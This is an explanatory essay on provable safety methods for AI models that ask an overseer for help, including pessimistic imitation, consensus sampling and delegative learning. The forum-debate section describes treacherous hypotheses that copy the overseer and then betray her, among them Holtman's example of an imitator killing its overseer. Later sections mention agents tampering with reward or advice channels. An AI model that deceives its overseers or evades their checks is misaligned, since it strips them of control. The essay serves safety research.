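θ = 1 − Σ<sub>*a*</sub> min<sub>π</sub> π(*a* | *h*)

where *h* is the history so far, the sum runs over the actions, and the minimum runs over the kept hypotheses.

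Suppose the lunch assistant has four hypotheses about what the manager does for vegan guests, with posterior probabilities of 0.60, 0.30, 0.08 and 0.02. Action A is to book the vegetarian café, and action B is to order something special at the noodle bar. Under the first three hypotheses, the probability of A is 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2 respectively, and B has the remaining probability.

With α = 0.1, the assistant keeps the second hypothesis because 0.30 is more than 0.1 × 0.90. It drops the third because 0.08 is less than 0.1 × 0.98, and also drops the fourth. The lowest probability is now 0.7 for A and 0.1 for B, so the assistant books the café 70% of the time, orders at the noodle bar 10% of the time, and asks the manager the other 20% of the time.

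With α = 0.05, the third hypothesis passes, because 0.08 is more than 0.05 × 0.98. The lowest probability for A falls to 0.2 while the lowest for B stays at 0.1, so the assistant asks 70% of the time. A smaller α makes the imitator more cautious because more hypotheses pass.

The rule separates ignorance about the manager from randomness in her choices. If every kept hypothesis gives noodles and pizza a probability of one half each, the lowest probabilities add up to 1 and the assistant never asks. If one hypothesis gives noodles a probability of 1 and another gives pizza a probability of 1, both lowest probabilities are 0 and the assistant always asks.

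### Why the minimum protects the overseer

Suppose that the overseer's true policy is among the kept hypotheses. The lowest probability of an action then cannot be higher than the overseer's own probability of taking it. When the imitator acts by itself, it does nothing more often than she would, and it never does what she would never do. Questions add some probability, because the overseer answers them by her usual policy, π<sub>d</sub>. The total is limited by

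P(*a*) ≤ (1 + θ) π<sub>d</sub>(*a*)

In the example with α = 0.1, suppose the second hypothesis is true, so the manager books the café 70% of the time. The assistant books it 70% of the time without asking and another 14% after asking, for a total of 84%, which is exactly 1.2 times her rate. If the third hypothesis is true, the protection fails because the assistant has dropped that hypothesis. The manager would book the café only 20% of the time, but the assistant would book it 74% of the time.

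Safety therefore depends on never dropping the true hypothesis. Theorem 2 of the paper gives the chance of this:

P(the true policy is always kept) ≥ 1 − α / *w*

Here *w* is the prior probability of the true policy. If *w* is one in a hundred and α is one in ten thousand, the chance is at least 99%, however long the imitator runs.

The proof treats the competition between hypotheses like a fair bet. A false hypothesis can gain on the true one if the overseer happens to do something it predicted better, but on average it does not gain. A gambler who makes only fair bets has at most one chance in a hundred of ever multiplying her money by a hundred. Likewise, the posterior of the true hypothesis has at most one chance in a hundred of ever falling to a hundredth of its starting value.

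### Why the questions become rarer

Disagreement among the leading hypotheses produces questions, and the answers lower the posteriors of the hypotheses that predicted badly. Theorem 1 limits how long this can go on. If |*A*| is the number of possible actions and θ<sub>*t*</sub> is the probability of asking at step *t*, then

E[Σ<sub>*t*</sub> θ<sub>*t*</sub>³] ≤ |*A*| α<sup>−3</sup> (24/*w* + 12)

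The sum covers the imitator's whole life, which may be endless. Since it is finite, the probability of asking must shrink towards zero.

The cube arises because the imitator sees the overseer's action only when it asks. For an observer who saw every action, the squared disagreement among its leading hypotheses would have a finite sum over time. The imitator asks with probability θ, so the proof multiplies the square by another θ.

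The imitator can keep asking questions forever even if the cubes of its probabilities of asking have a finite sum. For example, if the probability of asking at step *t* is 1/√*t*, the cubes add up to about 2.6. The imitator would ask about 200 times in the first 10,000 steps and about 2,000 times in the first million, so the share of steps with a question would fall from 2% to 0.2%. Whenever the sum is finite, the expected number of questions in the first *t* steps grows no faster than *t*<sup>2/3</sup>.

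The other theorems assume that the imitator never drops the true policy. By Theorem 3, the probabilities with which the imitator acts by itself approach the overseer's. Theorem 4 covers whole histories, including how the world responds. The KL divergence between a history with the imitator in charge and one with the overseer in charge also grows no faster than *t*<sup>2/3</sup>, so its average per step tends to zero.

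Theorem 5 shows that an event, such as a disaster, that would be extremely unlikely with the overseer in charge is also unlikely with the imitator in charge. Suppose the imitator asks with probability 0.1 at each of fifty steps. Each step can make a given course of events at most 1.1 times as likely as it would be with the overseer in charge, so fifty steps can make it at most about 117 times as likely. A one-in-a-billion disaster would still have a probability below one in eight million. The actual theorem gives a much weaker guarantee, because Theorem 1 limits the questions only on average, and the imitator could keep asking for unusually long in the histories that contain a disaster.

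Theorem 5 holds without a limit on how bad the disaster could be. Earlier guarantees for imitators relied on such a limit, such as a maximum loss of *T* points per run. Cohen and colleagues argue that this leaves out the important fact that people often have very good reasons for making some events extremely rare.

Theorems 4 and 5 also require that the world and the overseer respond to an action the same way regardless of who chose it. This condition would fail if visitors complained more about a booking because a machine made it.

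### The travel agency

Cohen and colleagues tested the imitator on a simulated travel agency, where an employee recommends restaurants to three clients. For each request, she decides whether the restaurant should have plenty of vegetarian dishes, a Michelin star, unfamiliar local specialities, and a look that suits Instagram. She says yes to each feature with a probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1, depending on the client. She works by intuition and could not write these probabilities down. There are twelve probabilities, one for each feature and client, and each has three possible values, so the imitator has 3<sup>12</sup>, or about 530,000, hypotheses about her.

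A client quits once some other set of probabilities makes the recommendations so far more than a hundred times as likely as the right set does. A client who always wants a Michelin star quits the first time the recommended restaurant doesn't have one.

The researchers set α to 10<sup>−14</sup> and ran the simulation 20 times, for 32,768 steps each. The imitator asked the employee 487 times per run on average, with a spread of 53, and no client ever quit. During most steps, no client needed anything, and every hypothesis predicted that the employee would do nothing. The clients made about 12,300 requests per run, so the imitator referred roughly 4% of them to the employee.

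At step 1,000 of one run, the kept hypotheses gave probabilities from 0.11 to 0.44 that the employee would choose a particular combination of features for one client. The best-supported hypothesis gave 0.22. The imitator cautiously chose that combination by itself with probability 0.11, half its best guess about the employee.

The simulated employee follows one of the 530,000 hypotheses exactly, so the simulation does not test what happens when the true policy is not among them. It also does not compare the imitator with any other method. A less cautious imitator might have kept all the clients with fewer questions.

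### How much the guarantees are worth in numbers

The travel agency needed far fewer questions than Theorem 1 allows. If all the hypotheses start with equal probability, the theorem's limit is about 2 × 10<sup>50</sup> questions for a run of 32,768 steps.

The limit is far too high to be useful even in much smaller problems. With two actions, a prior of one in a hundred for the true policy and an α of one in ten thousand, it is 4.8 × 10<sup>15</sup> queries. An imitator that made one decision a second and asked every time would take about 150 million years to reach it.

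Theorem 5 has the same problem. With the same numbers and only a hundred steps, it gives a limit below 1 only for events whose probability under the overseer starts with more than 1.5 million zeros after the decimal point. The strongest guarantee is that the imitator never commits acts whose probability under the overseer is exactly zero, as long as it keeps the true policy.

Cohen and colleagues call the dependence on α<sup>−3</sup> unfortunate and do not know whether a better proof could remove it. Since α has to be smaller than *w*, the limit on the number of questions grows at least as fast as 1/*w*⁴. They suggest having the overseer make all the decisions at first. If the false hypotheses mispredict her early decisions, the posterior of the true one rises quickly, and that posterior can then serve as the new prior. This fails if each false hypothesis goes wrong at a different time, because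 each answer then eliminates only one of them.

Choosing α is also difficult. The paper recommends setting it a few orders of magnitude below *w*, the prior probability of the true policy, but the designers do not know which policy that is. The right gap also depends on how much harm a mistake could do. A 1% chance of dropping the true policy may be acceptable for lunches, but not where one mistake could be catastrophic. Dividing α by a million cuts that chance to one in a hundred million but multiplies the limit on questions by 10<sup>18</sup>.

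### Hypotheses that behave well until it matters

Michael Cohen (2021) presented the result in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. Inner alignment is the problem of ensuring that training does not select a program with goals of its own. A hypothesis about the overseer can be any program, including a deceptive one that predicts her perfectly for years and then makes a false prediction when this serves its goal. Commenters on the post called such hypotheses treacherous.

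Cohen's defence is that the true hypothesis and the treacherous one make different predictions at that moment. If the overseer would never commit the harmful act, the true hypothesis gives it a probability of zero, so the lowest probability across the hypotheses is zero. The imitator then asks her instead of acting on the false prediction.

Paul Christiano questioned how many times the imitator would have to ask. His example has *N* hypotheses, one of them true, and *N* decisions. At most decisions, one false hypothesis predicts a wrong action and all the others predict the right one. At one decision, all the false hypotheses predict the same catastrophic action and only the true one predicts the right action. Because one hypothesis disagrees with all the others at every decision, the imitator cannot tell which decision is dangerous and has to ask every time. If the true hypothesis has a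 prior of one in a million, this could take a million questions. The total error of an ordinary Bayesian average grows only with the logarithm of the inverse prior, which is about 14 in this case.

Cohen agreed with the conclusion and added that the limit he had proved was even worse. But he thought the example was unrealistic, because a few observations would rule out most false hypotheses in large batches. After that, the number of questions would depend on how probable the treacherous hypotheses were compared with the true one.

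Christiano thought that this ratio could be enormous. A full description of a person might take a trillion bits, and it would not surprise him if the true hypothesis needed 100 bits more than a treacherous one. Under a prior that favours short programs, the treacherous hypothesis would then start out 2<sup>100</sup> (about 10<sup>30</sup>) times as probable as the true one.

Cohen expected the true hypothesis to be shorter than a treacherous one, because a treacherous program has to work out both what the overseer would do and when to betray her, while the true hypothesis only has to do the first. Christiano replied that a part can be longer than the program that produces it, since a short program can generate a longer one and then run it. He also pointed out that if Cohen's argument worked, designers could just use the shortest hypothesis and would not need this method. Neither had a way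 to measure the lengths.

Vanessa Kosoy, another commenter, sketched a rule that would need fewer questions in a simpler case. In the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, she assumed two possible actions and an overseer who always does the same thing in the same situation. She also assumed that the true hypothesis has a prior of at least δ and that all the treacherous ones together have at most ε. For each action, the agent adds up the prior probability of the surviving hypotheses that favour it. The agent takes an action if that action's total is more than ε above the other's, since the treacherous hypotheses are too improbable to explain such a lead. It also acts if the surviving hypotheses all agree, and otherwise it asks the overseer.

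At first, each question eliminates about half of the remaining probability. Once the remainder is close to ε, each question eliminates at least one hypothesis, and at most about ε/δ of them are left. The total is roughly

log(1/ε) + ε/δ

If ε is 1% and δ is one in a million, this means about 7 questions, then up to 10,000 more. Christiano accepted that the sketch settled the number of questions for a predictable person, but he still thought there was a significant probability that the ratio ε/δ is 2<sup>100</sup> or more.

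The commenters also disagreed about when treacherous hypotheses would make their false predictions. Cohen thought that many would choose the same few important moments, so a single question would eliminate many of them at once. Christiano answered that a competent planner would avoid moments when others were likely to trigger a question. Evan Hubinger suggested that the treacherous hypotheses might cooperate by copying the overseer until the imitator dropped the true hypothesis, and then all start making false predictions. Theorem 2 resolves Hubinger's case if α is small enough, because waiting does not make the true hypothesis more likely to drop out. The theorem does not resolve Christiano's objection, which is about how many questions the imitator would have to ask.

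Koen Holtman gave an example in which too large an α leads the imitator to kill its overseer. It starts with ten billion equally likely hypotheses that behave identically until the overseer is distracted, when all but the true one call for killing her. With an α of one in ten thousand, the imitator keeps only ten thousand hypotheses. The true one is almost certainly not among them, so the imitator kills her without asking. Its later questions get no response, which it records as a choice to do nothing, and it eventually concludes that doing nothing was always her policy. With an α below one in ten billion, the imitator keeps every hypothesis, and the true one makes it ask in time. Holtman then agreed that the method works for a finite set of hypotheses that includes the truth, provided α is small enough.

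Hubinger first objected that the paper assumed the problem away by treating a trained network as a perfect Bayesian reasoner. He withdrew this after Rohin Shah explained that Bayes' rule represents the training process, which chooses among hypotheses that may have goals of their own. He still objected that, in practice, developers train neural networks by gradient descent, which adjusts a single network step by step, ends at one that is easy to reach, and keeps no ranked list of alternatives. Training several networks may not help much, because networks trained in the same way tend to make the same mistakes.

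Vlad Mikulik raised the same concern about shared mistakes. Cohen agreed, and claimed to have solved the problem only for idealised Bayesian reasoning. Kosoy was more hopeful that the method would carry over, since she expects any effective learning algorithm to approximate Bayesian reasoning in some sense. She suggested that networks trained from different random starting points might stand in for the leading hypotheses.

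Adam Shimi objected that developers will have a strong incentive to abandon imitation if other kinds of AI can surpass people.

### An anchor for a more ambitious agent

One response to Shimi's objection is to let a second agent seek reward while keeping its behavior close to the imitator's. Staying close to an ordinary Bayesian imitator does not reliably constrain such an agent. In *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen and colleagues showed that the pessimistic imitator avoids this problem.

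Let ν(*a*) be the lowest probability that the kept hypotheses give to an action, and μ(*a*) the person's own probability of taking it. If the true hypothesis is among those kept, ν(*a*) is never greater than μ(*a*). Dividing by a smaller number gives a larger result, so for any agent π,

KL(π‖ν) = Σ π(*a*) log[π(*a*)/ν(*a*)] ≥ Σ π(*a*) log[π(*a*)/μ(*a*)] = KL(π‖μ)

An agent that stays within 10 nats of the anchor is therefore within 10 nats of the real person. The same argument applies to a whole sequence of actions.

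Cohen and colleagues sum up their new principle as "Don't do anything I mightn't do". If the manager would never write a fake review, the pessimistic imitator assigns that act zero probability, because the true hypothesis does. An agent with any finite limit on its divergence from the imitator therefore cannot write one.

The drawback is that the agent may have no permitted way to act. When the kept hypotheses disagree, the anchor's probabilities add up to less than 1, so every policy has some divergence from it. In the lunch example with α = 0.1, they add up to 0.8, and even the closest policy uses 0.22 nats of the allowance at each such decision. With α = 0.05, they add up to 0.3 and the closest policy uses 1.2 nats, so an allowance of 10 nats would cover only eight such decisions. If the hypotheses had no action in common, the divergence would be infinite.

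Cohen and colleagues therefore allow the agent to decline to act and recommend that it then ask a person. They cite Theorem 1 as encouraging evidence that the need for help will decline. However, that theorem concerns the number of questions asked by an imitator acting alone. An agent that seeks reward chooses different actions, which may lead it to situations where the hypotheses disagree more often.

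The anchor also limits how far the agent can outperform the person. It rules out brilliant plans that no person would ever carry out, just as it rules out fake reviews. Cohen and colleagues expect it to allow performance that is decently superhuman but well short of the best possible.

### From the ideal imitator to one that can run

Restricting the hypotheses to programs that run in linear time makes the imitator computable in principle, but there are far too many programs for a real machine to compare. Cohen and colleagues call it an open question how to approximate the imitator with a reasonable amount of computation, which is why they could not test the anchor on a language model. They consider a collection of separately trained models a possible first step. But where a mistake could be catastrophic, they would want a strong argument that the collection includes every important explanation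 of the person's behaviour.

The theorems also depend on realizability, the assumption that the overseer's exact policy is among the imitator's hypotheses. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda concede in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* that this is unrealistic in many settings, because a computer model of a person will always differ somewhat from the person. They think a close approximation would plausibly be enough if it also makes the bad events improbable, but they did not prove this. If every hypothesis is wrong in the same way, there is no disagreement among them to prompt the imitator to ask.

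A machine that perfectly predicts what its overseer would do still needs more information if it lacks her abilities. Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification*, studied learners that cannot reproduce the expert's behaviour everywhere, for example because a robot's body or senses differ from a person's. Such a learner will make some mistakes, and it has to interact with its environment to find out which ones are serious. Asking the person "What would you do?" does not provide that information. For example, if the person would walk a tightrope, a clumsy robot needs to practise on routes it can manage.

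*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) similarly uses agreement, but among a handful of existing AI models instead of an endless list of hypotheses. The program can draw outputs from each model and compute their probabilities, and it either produces an output or abstains. The designer must state a minimum number of safe models but does not need to know which ones are safe.

The paper introduces the idea with a simpler rule, which makes each output's probability proportional to the median of the probabilities the models give it. Suppose the first three lunch hypotheses were AI models, the first two were safe, and action B was harmful. The models give B probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.8. The median is 0.3, which comes from a safe model, and the unsafe model cannot raise it any higher.

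The paper proves that this rule's risk is at most the sum of the safe models' risks divided by their overlap. The overlap is the sum, over all outputs, of the lowest probability that any safe model gives that output. Here it is 0.8, the same sum that left the lunch assistant with a 20% chance of asking, so the risk is at most 0.4/0.8, or 0.5. The median rule needs a majority of safe models, and nobody knows how to sample from the median efficiently. Consensus sampling replaces the median rule with an efficient algorithm that abstains when it finds too little agreement.

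If the designer counts on only one model being safe, the limits on risk still hold, but a hostile model can force the program to abstain. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) therefore also requires that the system always have some chance of eventually giving a usable answer. It aims to limit risk and preserve that chance when fewer than half of the models are hostile, even if the hostile ones fully control their own probabilities.

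These methods need less computation than the pessimistic imitator because they do less. Consensus sampling combines fixed models, so it does not learn about a particular person from answers to its questions. It also requires enough of the models to be safe, an assumption that plays the same role as realizability. If all the models learned the same mistake from the same training data, they would agree on it, and the mistake would not cause the program to abstain.

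## Can asking for help prevent mistakes that cannot be undone?

Most learning programs improve by trial and error. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) use a problem called "Heaven or Hell" to show why this cannot be safe in general. An agent has two actions. One leads to a place where it earns a point at every step, the other to a place where it earns nothing, and it can never leave either place. The agent has no information about which action is which.

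Any rule that picks the right action in this world picks the wrong one in a world where the two actions are swapped. Choosing by coin toss loses half the points on average. The agent learns which action was right only by acting, when it is too late to use the answer. If it can ask someone who knows, it needs only one question to choose correctly.

Researchers score such agents by their regret, which is how much less total reward the agent is expected to earn than a reference policy, here the overseer's. If the overseer goes to Heaven and the agent to Hell, the agent's regret after *T* steps is *T* − 1. A good learner's regret is sublinear, meaning it grows more slowly than *T*, so the average loss per step shrinks towards zero.

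Most guarantees of sublinear regret either assume that there is no Hell or don't count the loss from entering it. Some reset the agent after every run, and others assume that it can get from any state to any other. Others compare the agent only with the best it could do from its current state, so an agent in Hell counts as a success because no action available there would earn more. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) points out that methods which explore at random eventually enter every trap they come across. That is acceptable in a simulator but not in surgery or on a spacecraft.

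### Learners that can say "I don't know"

To ask at the right time, an agent has to recognise what it does not know. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) made this a formal requirement, usually shortened to KWIK. The learner has a set *H* of hypotheses, one of which is true. At each step it receives an input, which an adversary may choose. It either predicts the output or answers "I don't know" and is then shown the output. With probability at least 1 − δ, every prediction must be within ε of the truth. The number of "I don't know" answers must stay below a fixed limit.

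If the outputs are not random and *H* is finite, a simple method works. The learner predicts only when all the remaining hypotheses agree. Otherwise it says "I don't know", sees the output, and discards every hypothesis that was wrong. This removes at least one hypothesis each time, so the learner says "I don't know" at most |*H*| − 1 times. The pessimistic imitator applies a similar idea to overseers who choose partly at random.

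Li and colleagues give the example of a bar where one regular always starts a fight unless a certain other regular is there to keep the peace. With ten regulars, there are 90 possible pairs of troublemaker and peacemaker, so an owner trying to predict fights has to say "I don't know" at most 89 times. If she instead memorised the result for every possible group of regulars, she might have to say it 1,024 times.

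A learner that never guesses may have to ask for help very often. Suppose an application succeeds only if certain boxes on a form are ticked, and the learner must find out which of the 40 boxes matter. A learner that may make mistakes can guess "no" whenever it is unsure, and it will be wrong at most 41 times. A KWIK learner, which never guesses, may have to say "I don't know" about 2<sup>20</sup> (a million) times, ignoring constants. Randomness also increases the number of observations needed. By Li and colleagues' formula, the learner needs up to 738 tosses to estimate a biased coin's chance of heads to within 0.05 with 95% confidence.

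KWIK also does not specify what the agent should do when it does not know. According to Walsh, Hewlett and Morrison's *Blending Autonomous Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning*, reinforcement learning agents usually assume that anything unknown earns the highest possible reward, so they try it. This explores a safe world efficiently, but in Heaven or Hell it is no better than choosing at random.

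Walsh and colleagues' agent explores what it can learn efficiently by itself and tells a teacher how much reward it expects to earn. The teacher gives a demonstration only if the teacher would earn much more. One demonstration can show the agent how to open a combination lock that might otherwise take 2<sup>*n*</sup> attempts, where *n* is the number of switches. The method saves the teacher's time but assumes that the agent's own failures do little harm.

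### When every step carries a risk of disaster

An agent that avoids disaster with probability 99.9% at each step may seem safe, but its chance of getting through a thousand steps is only 37%. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, therefore multiply the chances instead of adding up rewards. Let μ<sub>*t*</sub>(*s*, *a*) be the probability that action *a* in situation *s* avoids catastrophe at step *t*, if none has happened before. The agent's regret is

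Π<sub>*t*</sub> μ<sub>*t*</sub>(*s*<sub>*t*</sub>, overseer's action) − Π<sub>*t*</sub> μ<sub>*t*</sub>(*s*<sub>*t*</sub>, agent's action)

This is the overseer's chance of surviving all *T* steps minus the agent's. The whole difference has to approach zero as *T* grows, so a low average risk per step is not enough. The share of steps on which the agent asks a question also has to approach zero. The agent learns only from the overseer's answers. It never observes μ, because outcomes reveal whether a disaster happened but not how likely it was.

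The agent also needs a way to apply an answer to other situations. Plaut and colleagues assume local generalization, which means that an action the overseer would take in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar situation as the overseer's own choice there. Formally, if the agent in situation *s* does what the overseer would do in *s*′, its chance of avoiding catastrophe differs from the overseer's in *s* by at most *L* times the distance between *s* and *s*′. The constant *L* limits how quickly the danger can change with that distance.

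Even with this assumption, the general result is negative. If the number of questions an agent asks grows sublinearly in *T*, its regret approaches 1 in the worst case, meaning it almost certainly causes a catastrophe that the overseer would certainly have avoided.

The proof describes each situation by a number between 0 and 1 and divides this range into equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe, and the other has a small risk that is highest in the middle and falls to zero at the edges. Because both actions are safe at the edges, the safe action can change from one section to the next without violating local generalization. An answer in one section therefore reveals nothing about which action is safe in the others.

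Suppose there are a million steps, 10,000 sections and 1,000 questions, and *L* is 1. The agent asks nothing in at least 9,000 sections, so it has to guess there and is wrong about half the time, which makes roughly 450,000 wrong actions. The average risk per wrong action is only one in 40,000, but the agent's chance of surviving them all is about one in 77,000.

The proof depends on the number of sections. With a million sections, one for each step, the risk in each would be so small that the agent would survive with probability at least 61% even if it were always wrong. With fewer than 1,000 sections, it could ask about every one. Whenever the number of questions grows more slowly than the number of steps, some number of sections is far enough from both extremes for the proof to work.

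### What makes safety possible again

The overseer in this proof may follow any pattern across the sections, but real overseers are usually more regular. For example, an office manager might send guests by taxi whenever the restaurant is farther away than some fixed distance. No such rule sends guests to a nearer restaurant by taxi and to a farther one on foot, so the assistant learns about many other restaurants from each answer.

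The VC dimension measures this regularity. It is the largest number of situations for which a class of policies contains every possible combination of answers. It is 1 for the taxi rules, and in the proof it grows with the number of sections. Plaut and colleagues proved that an agent can make both its regret and its rate of asking approach zero if the overseer's policy belongs to a known class with finite VC dimension and the situations are not too concentrated on a few rare cases. If an adversary may choose the situations freely, the theorem requires a finite Littlestone dimension, which is a stricter measure. The taxi rules have an infinite Littlestone dimension.

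The guarantee needs both assumptions because a learnable class of policies limits the number of mistakes, while local generalization limits the danger of each one. Without local generalization, any departure from the overseer's action might be fatal, so the agent would have to avoid every mistake. Plaut and colleagues proved that this is impossible in general, even when the policy class has finite VC dimension.

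### Asking when a situation is unfamiliar

Avoiding disaster is not enough for a useful agent, which could satisfy that goal by achieving nothing. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut and colleagues extended the result to agents that also have to earn reward, in worlds with traps, no resets and infinitely many states. Their agent does the following at each step:

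1. An ordinary learning algorithm proposes an action, based on some of the overseer's earlier answers.
2. The agent finds the most similar earlier situation in which it asked because of unfamiliarity and the overseer chose that same action.
3. If the distance to that situation is more than a threshold *r*, the agent asks the overseer and does what she would do.
4. Otherwise it takes the proposed action. It also asks at random from time to time, to keep training the algorithm.

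Step 2 compares actions as well as situations. If the assistant proposes a steakhouse but the manager chose the vegetarian café for a similar guest, that answer does not make the steakhouse familiar.

The proof uses three reductions, each of which turns one problem into another that is already solved. It starts from a standard algorithm that receives the right answer at every step and makes few mistakes. If the algorithm receives the answer at only *k* randomly chosen steps out of *T*, the upper limit on its mistakes grows by a factor of about *T*/*k*.

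The next reduction adds the rule about unfamiliar situations. Every remaining mistake happens within distance *r* of a situation where the overseer chose the same action, so each adds at most *Lr* to the risk of catastrophe. The total risk is therefore at most *Lr* times the number of mistakes.

The last reduction converts this risk into lost reward. "Catastrophe" can stand for any event in which the agent ends up somewhere the overseer would not have gone. Such an event reduces the reward by at most one point per remaining step, so regret is at most *T* + 1 times the total risk, even if the agent never recovers.

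For a million steps and situations described by one number, the paper's settings give roughly 32,000 random questions and a threshold of 0.001, ignoring constants and logarithms. The agent makes about 32 mistakes with a total risk of 0.032, so its regret is at most about 32,000 points out of a million. The rule about unfamiliar situations adds only about 1,000 questions. Under the same simplifications, the earlier algorithm would ask roughly 100,000 questions but reduce the risk to 0.01.

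### The cost of describing situations in detail

With *n* numbers to describe a situation, both regret and questions grow as *T*<sup>(2*n*+1)/(2*n*+2)</sup>. The exponent is always below 1, so both are sublinear, but it approaches 1 quickly:

| Numbers describing a situation (*n*) | Exponent | Regret, or questions, in 1,000,000 steps | Steps until average regret is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/4 | 32,000 | 10<sup>8</sup> |
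| 2 | 5/6 | 100,000 | 10<sup>12</sup> |
| 5 | 11/12 | 316,000 | 10<sup>24</sup> |
| 10 | 21/22 | 534,000 | 10<sup>44</sup> |

These figures ignore constants and logarithms, so they show how the guarantee scales but do not predict any particular agent's performance. The guarantee scales this way because the agent needs about 1/*r*<sup>*n*</sup> answers to have one within distance *r* of every situation. When ten numbers, each between 0 and 1, describe a situation, the paper's formula gives *r* = 0.28 for a million steps. The agent then treats quite different situations as familiar and still has to ask more than half the time.

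Plaut and colleagues suggest starting with a set of recorded demonstrations, so that the agent does not have to cover the whole space with questions. They also say the algorithm is not ready for practical use, because it requires a known class of policies, full observation of the situation and perfect measurement of distances.

Measuring distance is the hardest of these to achieve. For example, a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray usually carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk jumped between those sizes, a measure based on size alone would wrongly treat the two cases as similar. The agent does not need to know *L* or the full measure of similarity, but it does need a reliable way to detect unfamiliar situations. The paper describes this as a major open problem, and in experiments trained agents often fail at it.

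The agent also has no way to improve on its overseer. It learns only from her answers and ignores the rewards, so it cannot find out that another action would have been better.

### A pessimist that seeks reward

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an agent that does use rewards. It has a list of world-models, which are hypotheses about what each action leads to and how much reward follows. It keeps the most probable ones until their combined posterior exceeds a fraction β, such as 95%. It then chooses the policy whose expected reward is highest in the worst of the kept worlds:

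π = argmax<sub>π</sub> min<sub>ν</sub> *V*<sub>ν</sub>(π)

where *V*<sub>ν</sub>(π) is the value of policy π in world ν, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Suppose the lunch assistant is considering a new restaurant and has three world-models, with probabilities of 0.70, 0.26 and 0.04. The new restaurant is worth 0.9 in the first world, 0.1 in the second and 0 in the third. The usual one is worth 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5. On average, the new restaurant looks better, at 0.66 against 0.57. With β = 0.95, the assistant keeps only the first two worlds and compares each restaurant's worst case in them. That is 0.1 for the new restaurant and 0.5 for the usual one, so it books the usual one.

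A pessimistic agent like this would rarely discover anything new, so it also needs an overseer. To decide whether to ask for help, the agent picks one world-model and one hypothesis about the overseer at random, according to their posterior probabilities. It calculates how well the overseer would do in that world, and lets the overseer choose if the result exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin. If the overseer would score 0.8 against the agent's 0.5, and the margin is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2, the agent asks with probability 15%. It always asks if its own worst-case value is zero.

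This agent may therefore ask even when it knows exactly what the overseer would do. It asks because her choice might earn more than its own cautious plan, whereas Plaut and colleagues' agent asks because the situation is unfamiliar.

Cohen and Hutter proved that the agent's policy eventually becomes at least as valuable as the overseer's, and that the probability of asking approaches zero. Their safety theorem shows that, for any event that has never happened before and falls within a chosen class of complexity, the designers can set β high enough that the agent will probably never be the first to cause it. The designers do not have to describe the event or even think of it.

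The theorem relies on the same kind of untested hypothesis that made ordinary Bayesian imitators unsafe. A rich enough list of world-models includes one that matches the real world until the event happens and gives no reward afterwards. If β is high enough, the agent keeps this model and expects to gain nothing by causing the event.

The theorem no longer protects against an event once the overseer has caused it. It also applies to good events, so a very pessimistic agent might never book a restaurant that the manager had not tried. A β high enough for one event may be too low for a more complicated one.

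The guarantee about reward has another gap. Plaut and colleagues point out that it compares the agent with the overseer placed in the agent's current position, so an agent already in Hell could satisfy it. Only the safety theorem can protect the agent from entering Hell. The agent also assumes that the true world is among its world-models. A very large list of models makes this plausible, but nobody can compute the agent's posterior over such a list in practice.

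### Doing better than a merely sane adviser

Kosoy obtained a stronger guarantee about reward by assuming much more about the world and the overseer. The world has finitely many states and actions, and the agent has a finite number *N* of hypotheses, each describing both the world and the overseer. The overseer must be "sane", meaning that she never takes an action that destroys long-term value and that in every state she takes an optimal action with at least some small probability *p*.

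The agent works in periods of fixed length. At the start of each period, it picks a hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities and follows the best policy for that hypothesis. Before each action, it checks whether every remaining hypothesis gives the overseer some chance of taking that action. If so, the action is safe, because a sane overseer never enters a trap. If not, the agent delegates, letting the overseer act and watching what she does. It also discards any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold η, because otherwise it could never take a tiny risk.

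Delegations become rare because the agent learns from each one. When it delegates an action, the overseer would never take that action under hypotheses with a total probability of at least η, but would take it with a probability above *p* under the hypothesis the agent is following. Watching her therefore helps the agent distinguish between these hypotheses. The agent starts with log *N* of uncertainty and each delegation removes on the order of η*p*, so the expected number of delegations is at most about log *N*/(η*p*).

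The regret in Kosoy's theorem is relative to the best possible policy, not to the overseer's. Suppose the manager picks at random among ten harmless restaurants. An assistant that always delegated would do no better than she does. Kosoy's agent learns from her choices that all ten are safe, and from the rewards which one the guests like best. It can do better than she does because she only has to show what is safe, not know what is best. But if she never chose the best restaurant, the assistant might never learn that it was safe.

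If the agent plans about a million steps ahead, the limit on its regret is on the order of 32,000 and the limit on its delegations is about 32, ignoring all other factors. But both limits also grow with *N*<sup>3/2</sup>, where *N* is the number of hypotheses. With a hundred hypotheses, this factor is 1,000, which raises the limit on delegations to 32,000 and the limit on regret above the total reward available. The guarantee about regret would then be informative only if the agent planned at least a trillion steps ahead.

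Having a finite number of states avoids the difficulty that higher dimension causes in Plaut and colleagues' setting, but it also makes the problem easier, because an agent with enough time could ask about every state. A real agent rarely meets exactly the same situation twice.

*New paper* (2019), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), mentions further results that Kosoy, then a research associate there, left out of the paper. Under certain assumptions, the agent never tampers with its reward or the channel through which it receives advice. Another version of the agent can limit catastrophes that the overseer could not have dealt with alone. MIRI acknowledges that the models still make many unrealistic assumptions. One is that the agent knows its reward function. A related design, delegative inverse reinforcement learning, does not require this.

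### When there is nobody to ask

An overseer may be asleep, or responsible for too many machines to answer them all. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026; first released October 2025) studies an agent that can abstain but has nobody to ask. The agent always earns zero when it abstains. When it commits, it follows a policy it already has, which earns at most one point but can lose any amount.

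The agent knows one situation in which committing is worthwhile, and the reward changes by at most *L* per unit of distance from it. A mistake at distance *d* therefore loses at most *Ld* in reward, so the agent can experiment near that situation, where its mistakes are harmful but tolerable.

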